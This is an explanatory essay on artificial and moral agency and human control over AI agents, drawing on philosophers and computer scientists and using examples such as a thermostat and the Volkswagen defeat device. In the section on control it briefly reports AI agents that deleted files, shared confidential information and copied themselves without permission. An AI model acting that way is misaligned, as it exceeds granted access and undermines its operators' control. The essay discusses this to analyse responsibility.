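# Artificial agency, moral agency and human control over artificial agents

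## What agency, moral agency and control mean

Artificial agency is the capacity of made things, such as computer programs and robots, to act. Whether any of them can act depends on what acting requires, and engineers, philosophers, lawyers and sociologists give different answers. In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that acts. A moral agent is one that can act rightly or wrongly and, on most accounts, one that others can hold responsible for what it does. Most senses in which people call a machine an agent require much less than moral agency. So when a machine does harm, people also want to know whether those who built or used it were in control, and what they controlled.

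The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces the earliest known English use of "agent" to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force that can act on matter. Chemists still use the word in this non-moral sense when they speak of bleaching agents. With software, it is easier to confuse this sense with moral agency, because programs now hold conversations and write code.

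### Acting and merely having effects

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, distinguish action from mere behaviour by comparing a person who tells a friend that it is time to go with an alarm clock that rings at the same moment. Either way, the friend learns the time and leaves. The person speaks because she wants her friend to be on time and thinks that speaking up will help, whereas the clock's mechanism and the hour somebody set are enough to explain the ringing. People may thank the speaker for remembering, but nobody praises the clock, or sues it when it fails, except as a joke.

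The standard philosophical account of this difference goes back to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On their view, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and to act intentionally is to act for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief a "primary reason", and claimed that it explains an action only if it also caused the action. Larry may also have wanted cream soda and known that Gus sold it, which would have justified the trip just as well. But if he went for the haircut, that desire for soda doesn't explain the trip. On Davidson's account, this is because only the desire for a haircut caused him to go.

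The main rival to this causal account is based on Anscombe's work. She distinguishes intentional actions by the special knowledge agents have of what they are doing, and by the particular sense in which one can ask them "Why?". For the question of machine agency, this disagreement matters less than the view both philosophers share, that an agent has a point of view from which its actions have something in their favor.

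On the standard view, a person's actions can include things she did not mean to do. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may alert a burglar she knows nothing about. On Davidson's account, alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the same movement was intentional under the description "flipping the switch". Similarly, the things a person does by intentionally building or using a machine can include causing results she did not foresee. Whether she deserves blame for those results is a separate question.

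On the broad view, anything that has effects is an agent, whether or not it acts for reasons. This includes alarm clocks and rain, so agency is "virtually everywhere", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. Johnson and Verdicchio call this causal agency and use "intentional agency" for acting out of one's own intentions. They accept that artefacts have causal agency but regard talk of a machine's intentions as a metaphor.

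Neither view alone is very useful for understanding machine agency. On the broad view, every program is an agent, but so are ordinary objects such as doorstops, so calling a program an agent in this sense doesn't distinguish it from other things. On the standard view, an agent must have beliefs and desires, and philosophers disagree about what it takes to have those. Some require internal states of the right kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "far from obvious" that artificial systems have any. Much of the later argument about machines is a search for a view between these two.

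### Doing wrong and suffering it

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) distinguishes causal from moral responsibility using the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child is causally responsible because her action broke the plate, but she is not morally responsible because she cannot yet make decisions based on moral principles or values. Her parent may well be morally responsible, because the parent helped to cause the breakage by not watching her, had a duty to watch her, and is a moral agent. Resnik and colleagues require all three conditions. Mechanics also use the causal sense when they say that a faulty fuel pump was responsible for a loss of power, and they repair or replace the pump without blaming it.

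The parent never touched the plate, but moral responsibility can fall on someone further back in the chain of causes than whoever did the damage, and failing to act can be enough to make them responsible. The child's innocence does not by itself make the parent guilty, though. If the parent had been holding the child's hand when an earth tremor knocked them both into the shelf, nobody would have been to blame for the broken plate.

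Philosophers disagree about what makes a causal agent a moral agent. Resnik and colleagues require moral understanding and the motivation to act on it, while others require less.

The child cannot yet do wrong, but the shopkeeper would wrong her if he slapped her. That makes her a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. An ordinary adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient, and the plate is neither. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, likewise separates the question of whether something deserves moral concern from the question of whether it is capable of moral action. This distinction is worth keeping for machines, because an argument that nobody can sensibly blame a program does not show that nobody could wrong it.

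### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Engineers call a system autonomous when it operates without step-by-step human direction. Moral philosophers use the word for a being that governs its own conduct in the way responsibility seems to require. Tollon takes the distinction from Deborah Johnson and Noorman, who describe moral autonomy as the capacity to choose freely how one acts. They argue that rules about how a being ought to behave would make no sense if it lacked that capacity.

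Two things can perform the same function without being morally alike. In an example Tollon also takes from Johnson's work, a traffic light and a police officer both direct cars through a junction. The light works without an operator, so it has modest autonomy in the engineering sense. The officer can decide to wave an ambulance through or to take a bribe, and is accountable for either choice.

Tollon would rather drop the word. He objects that the moral sense brings in the dispute over free will, which philosophers would have to settle for humans before they could say anything about machines, and that the engineering sense misdescribes how people develop these systems. The first objection has some force. We can tell without a theory of free will that a traffic light makes no choices, but the phrase "chooses freely" is too vague to decide harder cases. The engineering sense is more difficult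 to give up, because people who buy or regulate machines need some word for how far a machine can run unattended.

Neither kind of autonomy implies the other, and neither implies a loss of control. A washing machine, for example, can run unattended for two hours without its owner losing control of it in any worrying sense. Johnson and Verdicchio note that "autonomy" often suggests something beyond human control to journalists and the public, while AI researchers use the word for many different sorts of computation.

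### Language-model agents

The artificial agents that now get the most attention use language models. A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text instead of writing rules of grammar into it. The first popular chatbots, such as the original ChatGPT, put a language model behind a chat window and only produced text for a person to read.

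A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs have effects outside the conversation. Suppose a user asks the agent to arrange a meeting with a colleague next week. An ordinary program passes the model the request and a list of available tools, such as a calendar and an email account. The model produces a line of text naming the calendar in an agreed format. The program treats this line as a command, opens the calendar and adds its entries to the model's input. The model then produces more text, perhaps an invitation, which the program sends. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or some limit stops it. The model itself only produces text, which has effects outside the conversation because people have connected the model to tools.

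This arrangement lets the system choose how to do the task. Resnik and colleagues imagine a scientist who assigns a research project to such a system without specifying the steps and gets back a draft paper two weeks later. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that the humans who operate these systems still mostly set the goals, and that the systems are free to choose sub-goals and plans.

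Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, speaking at a symposium in May 2026, denied that language models are agents in the standard sense. She argued that they reproduce statistical patterns in text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that behaving like an agent does not show that they have them. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI has genuine agency, partly because they believe it operates within rigid, pre-programmed objectives.

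Hattiangadi's reason looks the better of the two. The user typed in the meeting with the colleague, which nobody had programmed in advance. The goal still came from outside the system, but human goals also come in good part from biology and upbringing, and Jeff Sebo, another philosopher at the symposium, warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people. This comparison with humans doesn't answer Hattiangadi's objection, because she doubts that the system has anything that deserves to be called a goal, wherever it came from. Her opponents would have to say what a goal is and show that these systems have one.

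### Three things to control

The question of who controls a machine rarely has a single answer, because there is more than one thing to control. For example, a trainer may teach a guard dog to attack, hold and let go on command, and then sell it to the owner of a scrapyard.

While the trainer stands beside the dog, she controls its behaviour because she can start, redirect and stop it. Once she has sold the dog, she has no say over its use. The new owner decides whether to use it to guard his yard or to frighten a tenant. But if the dog obeys only the trainer's voice, he cannot call it off after it has seized somebody's arm, so he controls its use but not its behaviour.

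The dog also has potentialities, which are things it could do in some circumstances, whether or not anyone intended them or has seen them. It may be able to clear a fence it has never tried to jump. It may attack a running child, though no child has ever run past it. Breeding and training shape what a dog could do. Chains and muzzles prevent some of it, but they only protect against dangers that someone anticipated.

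For any artificial agent, we can ask whether people control three things: its behaviour while it runs, how others use it, and what it has the potential to do.

Engineering autonomy most directly affects behaviour. A driverless car has to avoid an accident in a split second, with no time to consult a human controller. Chai and Railton conclude that this sort of autonomy reduces human control or oversight. The passenger controls the car's use by naming the destination, but has almost no control over how it takes the next bend.

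Control of use can fail even when the machine works perfectly. Resnik and colleagues worry that AI systems without proper oversight could carry out research that helps someone make a bioweapon. In the worst case, the system does exactly what its user asks, so making it more obedient would increase the danger.

Potentialities are the hardest of the three to grasp. Chai and Railton think the old view that an algorithm can only yield what its makers build into it or feed it is increasingly out of date. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found entirely new moves. Its developers report that its play improved as they removed human input. They had chosen the games and could have switched the program off at any time, but they could not have listed its moves in advance.

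A lack of control over a system's potentialities becomes dangerous when the system has tools that can affect the world. A surprising chess move harms nobody, but Resnik and colleagues cite reports of AI agents that deleted files, shared confidential information and made copies of themselves without permission. To control the potentialities of such a system, somebody would need to know what else it could do, and past incidents are only limited evidence of that.

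### Why the definition matters

People tend to hold whoever they name as the agent responsible for the result. Johnson and Verdicchio think the debate is heated partly because of this habit. If programs are agents, it can seem that they might also be moral agents and take the blame when technology goes wrong. Johnson and Verdicchio also think that an explanation that mentions only humans leaves out what the artefact contributed, and they propose a joint "triadic" agency of user, designer and artefact.

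*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) argues that the choice of definition has consequences beyond semantics. Many AI systems qualify as agents if an agent is anything that represents its surroundings and acts on them to meet a goal, but not if an agent must decide according to its own desires. Where ethics is at stake, Dai proposes that people stop treating AI as an agent and treat it as the outcome of a political contest between people who want different things. They would then ask who made the decisions that produced the system and whether those people had the standing to make them.

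Resnik and colleagues expect companies that sell or use AI agents to try to avoid liability, and they think this financial pressure may encourage moves to give AI systems legal agency. They hold that a human researcher must answer for whatever a research agent contributes, which is one reason they refuse to call such a system a scientist or list it as an author.

When a child breaks a plate in a gift shop, everyone knows that the parent must answer for it. An AI agent can delete files in the same causal sense that the child broke the plate, but knowing this is not enough to determine whether the user who typed the request, the firm that connected the tools or the developer that trained the model should answer for the deletion.

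## A thermostat: agency defined by behaviour

A thermostat is about the simplest machine that philosophers and computer scientists have seriously discussed as an agent. A thermostat set to 20°C measures the temperature of the room and switches the heater on when the reading falls below 20 and off when it rises above 20. Hardly anyone thinks it has a reason for this in Davidson's sense, a desire and a belief that together cause what it does. But unlike an alarm clock's ringing, its switching both depends on the temperature of the room and changes it. Several definitions of agency rely only on behaviour of this kind, so people can apply them to a machine without first deciding whether it has a mind.

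### Definitions from computer science

In the 1990s, computer scientists who wrote programs called agents needed to say how these differed from other programs. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) distinguishes a weak notion of agency from a strong one. An agent in the weak sense is a computer system with four properties. It is autonomous, meaning that it works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. It has social ability, so it can exchange messages with other agents and perhaps with people. It is reactive, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time. It is also pro-active, meaning that it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals rather than only responding to events. The strong notion adds mental terms such as belief, desire and intention.

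The thermostat is reactive, and it is autonomous to the extent that it works without anyone operating the switch. It has no social ability, unless turning the dial counts as sending it a message. Pro-activeness is harder to judge, because everything the thermostat does is a response to a reading, yet those responses serve a goal. Slides for Wooldridge's *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* nevertheless list it as a trivial agent, and Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) explain that such agents are trivial because their decision making is. In the slides, autonomous action in some environment is enough for agency, and reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability are now required only for an agent to be intelligent.

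Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared about ten existing definitions of an agent. A popular textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. They proposed a narrower definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in ways that affect what it senses later. The agenda can come from evolution, as in animals, or from a designer.

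Their test case was a payroll program, which takes in the hours people worked and puts out their pay. It is not an agent, because its output does not normally affect its later input, and it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document is usually not an agent for the same reasons, but one that corrects a person's words as she types might be.

The thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, because the heat it releases changes its next reading and it keeps running all winter. They accept this with some embarrassment, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". They may have accepted it too quickly, because they also hold that every agent on their definition is goal-oriented, which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment. A thermostat only responds to its environment, so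 either it is not an agent or being goal-oriented requires less than they wrote.

Their definition also makes agency depend on a thing's surroundings. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room. By the same reasoning, a thermostat stops being an agent when somebody unplugs the heater, because its switching no longer affects what it senses.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described different strategies, or stances, that an observer can use to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, we work from what somebody designed it to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs.

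All three stances give the same prediction for the thermostat. An engineer could trace the current through the circuit, a householder could rely on the manual, and a child could say that the thermostat wants the room at 20°C, believes that it is at 18°C and will therefore turn on the heater. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) reports that Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and compares it with two of his other examples, a falling stone and a game-playing computer. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict that path directly. For the game-playing computer, the intentional explanation is simpler than the mechanical one. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reacts to a board position without searching ahead. A mechanical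 description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, but anyone can grasp that "it wants to win" and predict strong moves.

This gives a reason to treat some things as agents and not others, but the reason is about what is useful to the person predicting their behaviour. Someone who shares Hattiangadi's doubts about language models can agree that the intentional stance predicts a thermostat's behaviour well and still deny that the thermostat believes anything.

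### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, also make agency depend on how somebody describes a system, but they specify in advance what the description must contain. An observer first chooses a level of abstraction, the set of features she will record. The system is an agent at that level if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes.

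Suppose the observer records the temperature and whether the heater is on. The thermostat is interactive, because a fall in temperature switches the heater on. It is not autonomous, because the heater switches only after the temperature changes, and it is not adaptable, because its rule never changes. Now suppose she records only whether the heater is on and when the householder turns the dial. She sees the heater come on when nobody has touched the dial, so at this level the thermostat is autonomous, but only because she no longer records the temperature. It still isn't adaptable, so Floridi and Sanders's criteria exclude it at both levels, although it counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition.

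Their paper cites Donald Michie's 1961 account of a machine for which the level matters even more. Michie (1963) gives its full name as the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, or MENACE. It had a matchbox for each of 287 essentially different positions, and the beads in each box stood for possible moves. A person found the box for the current position and drew a bead at random to decide MENACE's move. After a win, the person added beads of the colours drawn, and after a loss, they removed some, so successful moves became more likely in later games.

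At a level that includes only the moves of a single game, MENACE is interactive, because its moves depend on its opponent's. It is also autonomous, because it plays first and so makes its opening move without responding to anything. But it is not adaptable, and therefore not an agent, because its way of choosing moves does not change during one game. At a level that includes the moves of several hundred games, MENACE gradually abandons the moves that lost, so it meets all three criteria. If the level also includes the beads and the rule for adding and removing them, MENACE is again not adaptable, because that rule never changes. If the level includes the person who opens the boxes, MENACE is no longer autonomous.

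It seems odd that looking inside a machine should make it less of an agent. Any computer program that learns does so by a fixed procedure, so no such program is adaptable when described in enough detail. If human brains obey fixed physical laws, one could say the same about people. Defenders of the method can answer that the right amount of detail depends on the observer's purpose. Somebody who wants to beat MENACE at noughts and crosses needs to know how its play changes from game to game, even if she built the boxes herself. That seems a fair answer, but it means that whether the machine is an agent depends on the observer's purpose.

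Floridi and Sanders list the wider class of agents as the main drawback of their approach. They also claim that such agents can be moral agents without free will or mental states. *Levels of abstraction and morality*, a critical chapter on their work, finds problems with all three criteria and criticises the account for essentially reducing moral agents to systems viewed at a particular level of abstraction.

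### Comparing two explanations

Dennett left it to the observer to judge whether the intentional stance is worth taking. Orseau and colleagues replaced that judgement with a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of explanation: the system is a device, with a rule linking its inputs to its outputs, or it is an agent, which has a goal and mostly chooses the best available action for reaching it. The observer lists the rules and goals she thinks possible and gives each a weight.

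Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules according to their weights. Let A be the same average over the goals. If the observer starts with even odds between agent and device, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here is a small version for the thermostat, without the allowance that Orseau and colleagues make for occasional mistakes. The observer records only whether the room is cold or warm, and sees that the heater is on whenever it is cold and off whenever it is warm. Four rules are possible: always on, always off, on when cold, and on when warm. Each gets a weight of 1/4. Only "on when cold" fits, and it fits perfectly, so D = 1/4. She also thinks of three goals the thermostat might have, which are to keep the room near 20°C, to make it as hot as possible and to make it as cold as possible. Each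 gets a weight of 1/3, and again only one fits, so A = 1/3. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4) = 4/7, or about 57%.

Then she thinks of a fourth goal, to get as far from 20°C as possible. Each goal now has a weight of 1/4, A falls to 1/4, and the probability drops to exactly 50%. For every goal there is now one rule that produces the same behaviour, so explaining the thermostat by its goals gains her nothing. Watching it for another winter would not help, because both explanations would still predict its behaviour perfectly. This is why Orseau and colleagues say the thermostat is on a knife edge.

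The result can be very different for a more complicated system. The heating controller of an office block, for example, might face ten different combinations of weather, hour and occupancy and turn the boiler on or off in each, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible rules. If one of four goals predicts the right response in all ten situations, then A = 1/4 and D = 1/1,024, and the probability that the controller is an agent is 256/257, or about 99.6%.

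Orseau and colleagues tried the full calculation on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation was that the triangle chose each move from its last move and what was in front of it, and the agent explanation was that it was heading for one of the balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, their figures imply odds of about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was far more probable. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, but the agent explanation was still more probable because no simple pattern of reactions would easily have taken it there.

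Two results show how much the answer depends on the observer's assumptions. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation classed it as an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, and as a device otherwise. In another run, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps. Neither explanation fitted well, but the calculation allowed only those two, and it gave a 92% probability of a device. The experimenters could also steer the triangle themselves, but the calculation only compares two descriptions of a path, so it cannot show what produced the path.

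### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it selects its actions, if those actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues argue that looking at what a system actually does is not enough to identify an agent. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything chosen for the purpose, so an observer who sees only the result might take it for a system with a goal, even though the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider. They also think that the method of Orseau and colleagues works badly for systems with very few possible actions,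 and the thermostat calculation above supports this.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with a probability of only 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

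0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse steps left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it should step right. Suppose the experimenters then move the cheese so that it is on the left nine times out of ten. Stepping left now gives the mouse the 0.70 chance, and a mouse that is after the cheese will switch once it has had enough trials to learn this. Its best choice would also reverse if the ice were so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way.

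Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. They change one feature of the world at a time, give the system a chance to learn of the change, and check whether its policy changes. To find out what the system is aiming at, they remove each variable's effects on other variables and check whether the system still responds. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so being in a particular square is not its goal.

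Kenton and colleagues imagine altering the thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. At 18°C, the thermostat switches the machine on. The room cools to 17°C, but the thermostat leaves the machine on and the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat does not adapt by switching it off, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it to switch the machine on when the room is warm. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count this larger system as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

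A thermostat that learns could pass the test without its designers. Suppose it tries both settings, tracks which one brings the room closer to 20°C and uses that one more often. After the change to the heater, it would make the room colder for a while and then reverse its rule. If the manufacturer let it learn only in the factory and then fixed its rule, it would behave like the learning thermostat in an ordinary house but fail the test. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They regard the training process as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces.

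The two formal tests can therefore give opposite answers. Orseau and colleagues think that AlphaGo's policy network strongly invites the intentional stance, even though it only reacts to the board. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count it as an agent, because its policy is fixed. Someone who only wants to predict a system's next move can use the goal that best fits its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' test is better for judging whether the system will keep serving that goal when circumstances change, because it checks whether the system can adapt. But it is much harder to carry out, since somebody has to alter the world and make sure the system can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues also report some failures of their method. For instance, it wrongly identifies a person and a robot as a single agent when they share exactly the same goal.

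*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts their definition to AI systems under the name "functional agency", which concerns how a system behaves, not whether it has experiences. The definition is harder to apply to language-model agents. Developers usually fix the model before anyone uses it, but if a user tells it that the delete command now only archives files, the model may well produce different commands. We could call this a new policy, or the same policy with a new input.

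### Does this make almost everything an agent?

Critics of broad definitions of agency often worry that these definitions exclude nothing. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives this worry some mathematical support. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, and a rock fits the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. More generally, if we assume that a system values every outcome equally, then anything it does is as good as any alternative. So at least one goal always fits a system's behaviour perfectly, and requiring an agent to have a goal excludes nothing unless we also restrict which goals count.

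Russell and Norvig's definition is the most open to this objection, but they meant the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Franklin and Graesser's definition is narrower, though perhaps not by as much as they hoped. Suppose a firm schedules its payroll program to run every month and has it check the bank balance before paying anyone. Each month's wages lower the balance it checks the next month, so its output affects what it senses later, and it runs for years. It is hard to see why these changes should make an ordinary payroll program an agent. Franklin and Graesser concede that their class of agents is "too large to be useful as is" and expect others to add requirements, such as learning or planning, for particular purposes.

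Dennett can exclude the stone because treating it as an agent doesn't help to predict it. The objection is weakest against Kenton and colleagues' definition, which excludes rocks and even plain thermostats, at least until they count the process that created an object as part of the system. A doorstop's maker would have given it a different shape if doors worked differently, so a doorstop together with the process that made it is presumably an agent too. But the part of this system that adapts is a person, whom everyone already counted as an agent.

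A very broad definition of agency may be harmless in a programming textbook, where little follows from calling something an agent. It misleads people when they take the word "agent" to imply things the definition doesn't support, for instance that an agent must be the one to blame.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, reply to the puzzle about rocks and thermostats by arguing that whether a system is an agent depends on how one assesses it. They start from four conditions, taken largely from earlier work by Xabier Barandiaran and others. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in light of that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires first making a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

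Somebody has to decide whether the thermostat's boundary includes only the sensor and switch or the heater as well. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings depending on what she is doing with it. Enactive theorists, who tie agency to the way living things maintain themselves, would say that a real agent produces its own boundary, but the thermostat does not produce one.

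To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, an observer has to choose which causes to include in her model. Kenton and colleagues accept that their own test depends on this choice. One of their examples is a learning program with two parts, a critic that estimates how much reward each action would bring and an actor that chooses actions based on those estimates. A detailed causal diagram of this program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser one contains a single agent, and they regard both diagrams as accurate.

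The observer also needs a principle for ruling out silly goals like the rock's, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations. She might say that the thermostat adapts whenever it turns on the heater, or that it has followed one unchanging rule since it left the factory. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The observer faces the same choice with the language-model agent whose user redefines the delete command.

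If this is right, it explains why Franklin and Graesser count the thermostat as an agent, Floridi and Sanders do not at either of the levels above, and Kenton and colleagues do only when it is taken together with its designers. They use different frames, and each could be right relative to their own.

The argument that agency depends on such choices is persuasive, although Abel and colleagues say they have not yet defined a frame mathematically or proved their claim. Their statement that the choices are arbitrary seems too strong. A passenger walking along a train moves at one speed relative to the carriage and at another relative to the track. If she wants to know whether she will reach the buffet before it closes, she should use her speed relative to the carriage, so the choice is not arbitrary. Similarly, once somebody has chosen the variables for a thermostat, an experiment can show whether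 its policy changes when the heater does. Floridi and Sanders recognised the danger of relativism in their own approach and discussed it in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), where they distinguish levels of abstraction from conceptual schemes.

If agency is relative to a frame, however, the question "Is this machine an agent?" has no answer until a frame is specified, and people who disagree about it may disagree only about which frame to use. Abel and colleagues admit that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could become one, but a frame that is useful to an engineer may not be useful to a court, and a company that wants to avoid liability has its own reasons for where it draws the boundary. The argument also applies to people, which anyone who holds the standard philosophical account will find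 hard to accept. On that account, a woman who tells her friend that it is time to go is acting for a reason, however an observer describes her.

Suppose a builder mistakenly connects a thermostat to a cooling unit, and the pipes in the house freeze. By Kenton and colleagues' test, there is no agent if we consider the thermostat alone, but there is one if we include its designers. The designers, however, had designed the thermostat correctly for the heater they expected. The owner wants to know who connected the wrong machine and whether anyone should have checked the work, and he can find out both without deciding whether the thermostat is an agent.

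## The Volkswagen defeat device: agency shared by people and software

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered that diesel cars Volkswagen had sold in the United States contained a defeat device, which American law defines as any device that bypasses or disables a required part of a car's emissions controls. Johnson and Verdicchio explain that Volkswagen's device was software that could detect emissions tests using the car's sensors. During a test, it adjusted the catalytic converters and valves so that the exhaust was clean. In ordinary driving, it turned this equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

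Mechanically, the defeat device is similar to a thermostat, which also reads a sensor and switches equipment on and off. But the software was part of a fraud, and people wanted to know whom to blame. Johnson and Verdicchio know of nobody who held the software responsible, although the fraud depended on it. Its makers had not lost control of it either, since it did what they had written it to do. Because people were so clearly at fault, the case is useful for asking what the software contributed, and then what would change if the software had come up with the fraud.

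### Who has answered for the fraud

In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a former top engineer, to two years and seven months. The other two got suspended sentences. All four appealed, and according to inSüdthüringen's *Neuer Dieselprozess*, they see themselves as scapegoats. US courts moved faster, and the former managers they sent to prison have long since served their terms.

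Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence of 21 months for fraud and had to pay €1.1 million, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. His conviction became final in December 2025.

The courts have not settled what Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive at the time, knew. He resigned within days of the scandal. Prosecutors argue that he knew details of the illegal software by May 2014 at the latest, according to Trend's *Manažéri Volkswagenu sú vinní, súd v kauze Dieselgate rozhodol*. He denies any criminal responsibility, and the court has provisionally halted his case because he is unfit to stand trial. In May 2026, finanzen.at's *Ex-Chef der Motorenentwicklung* (2026) reported that a former head of engine development, who had already been convicted, said the board had known nothing of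 the manipulation. The trials continue, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) describes a fifth trial in Braunschweig, with six defendants, more than eleven years after the fraud came to light.

Volkswagen has paid far more than any of its managers. The company puts the cost of the scandal at about €33 billion, according to cash.ch's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*. In a 2021 settlement, Winterkorn agreed to pay the company €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million. A court in Celle has since voided Stadler's part because Volkswagen had told its shareholders too little about what he could afford. Volkswagen disagrees with the ruling and may appeal.

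### Three conceptions of machine agency

The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguish three senses in which an artefact can be an agent, which Tollon sets out and criticises. In one sense, an artefact is a causally efficacious agent if it makes a substantial contribution to an outcome in conjunction with people. A hammer has effects but is only a tool, because it cannot perform or represent any part of its task unless somebody swings it. A search engine counts as an agent because its programmers specified what it should do when somebody types in a query. The defeat device clearly qualifies too, since its code specified what should happen during a test.

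A surrogate agent acts on behalf of someone else, as a stockbroker does when buying shares for a client. Online trading systems now do much of this work, within limits the client sets but without anyone specifying each step. Johnson and Noorman draw an analogy between these systems and brokers, but do not claim that the two make decisions in the same way. Johnson and Powers observe that debates about computers as moral agents have generally assumed an agent with a first-person point of view. A broker puts the client's interests first, so a system could fill the broker's role without having interests of its own.

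We can think of the defeat device as a surrogate for a dishonest employee who rides in every car and turns on the emissions controls whenever he sees an inspector. His client is Volkswagen, or whoever at the company wanted the cars to pass, though the driver paid for the car. But a human employee could refuse, or call the EPA. Human surrogates also usually have duties that limit what they may do for a client. Some lawyers, for instance, may not take on clients with conflicting interests. The software had only the limits its programmers wrote.

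Johnson and Noorman's third conception is autonomous agency. The defeat device was autonomous in the engineering sense because it detected tests without a signal from anyone. But Johnson and Noorman reserve moral autonomy for human beings.

### Moral entities that are not moral agents

Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006) argues that computer behavior meets four of the five traditional conditions of moral agency. The missing condition is an intending to act that arises from the agent's freedom. Johnson thinks computers have no mental states, and that even if we could interpret them as having some, they would still lack this one. But she rejects the view that morality applies only to the people who use computers. She calls a computer system a moral entity because, unlike a natural object, it has makers who designed it to do certain things.

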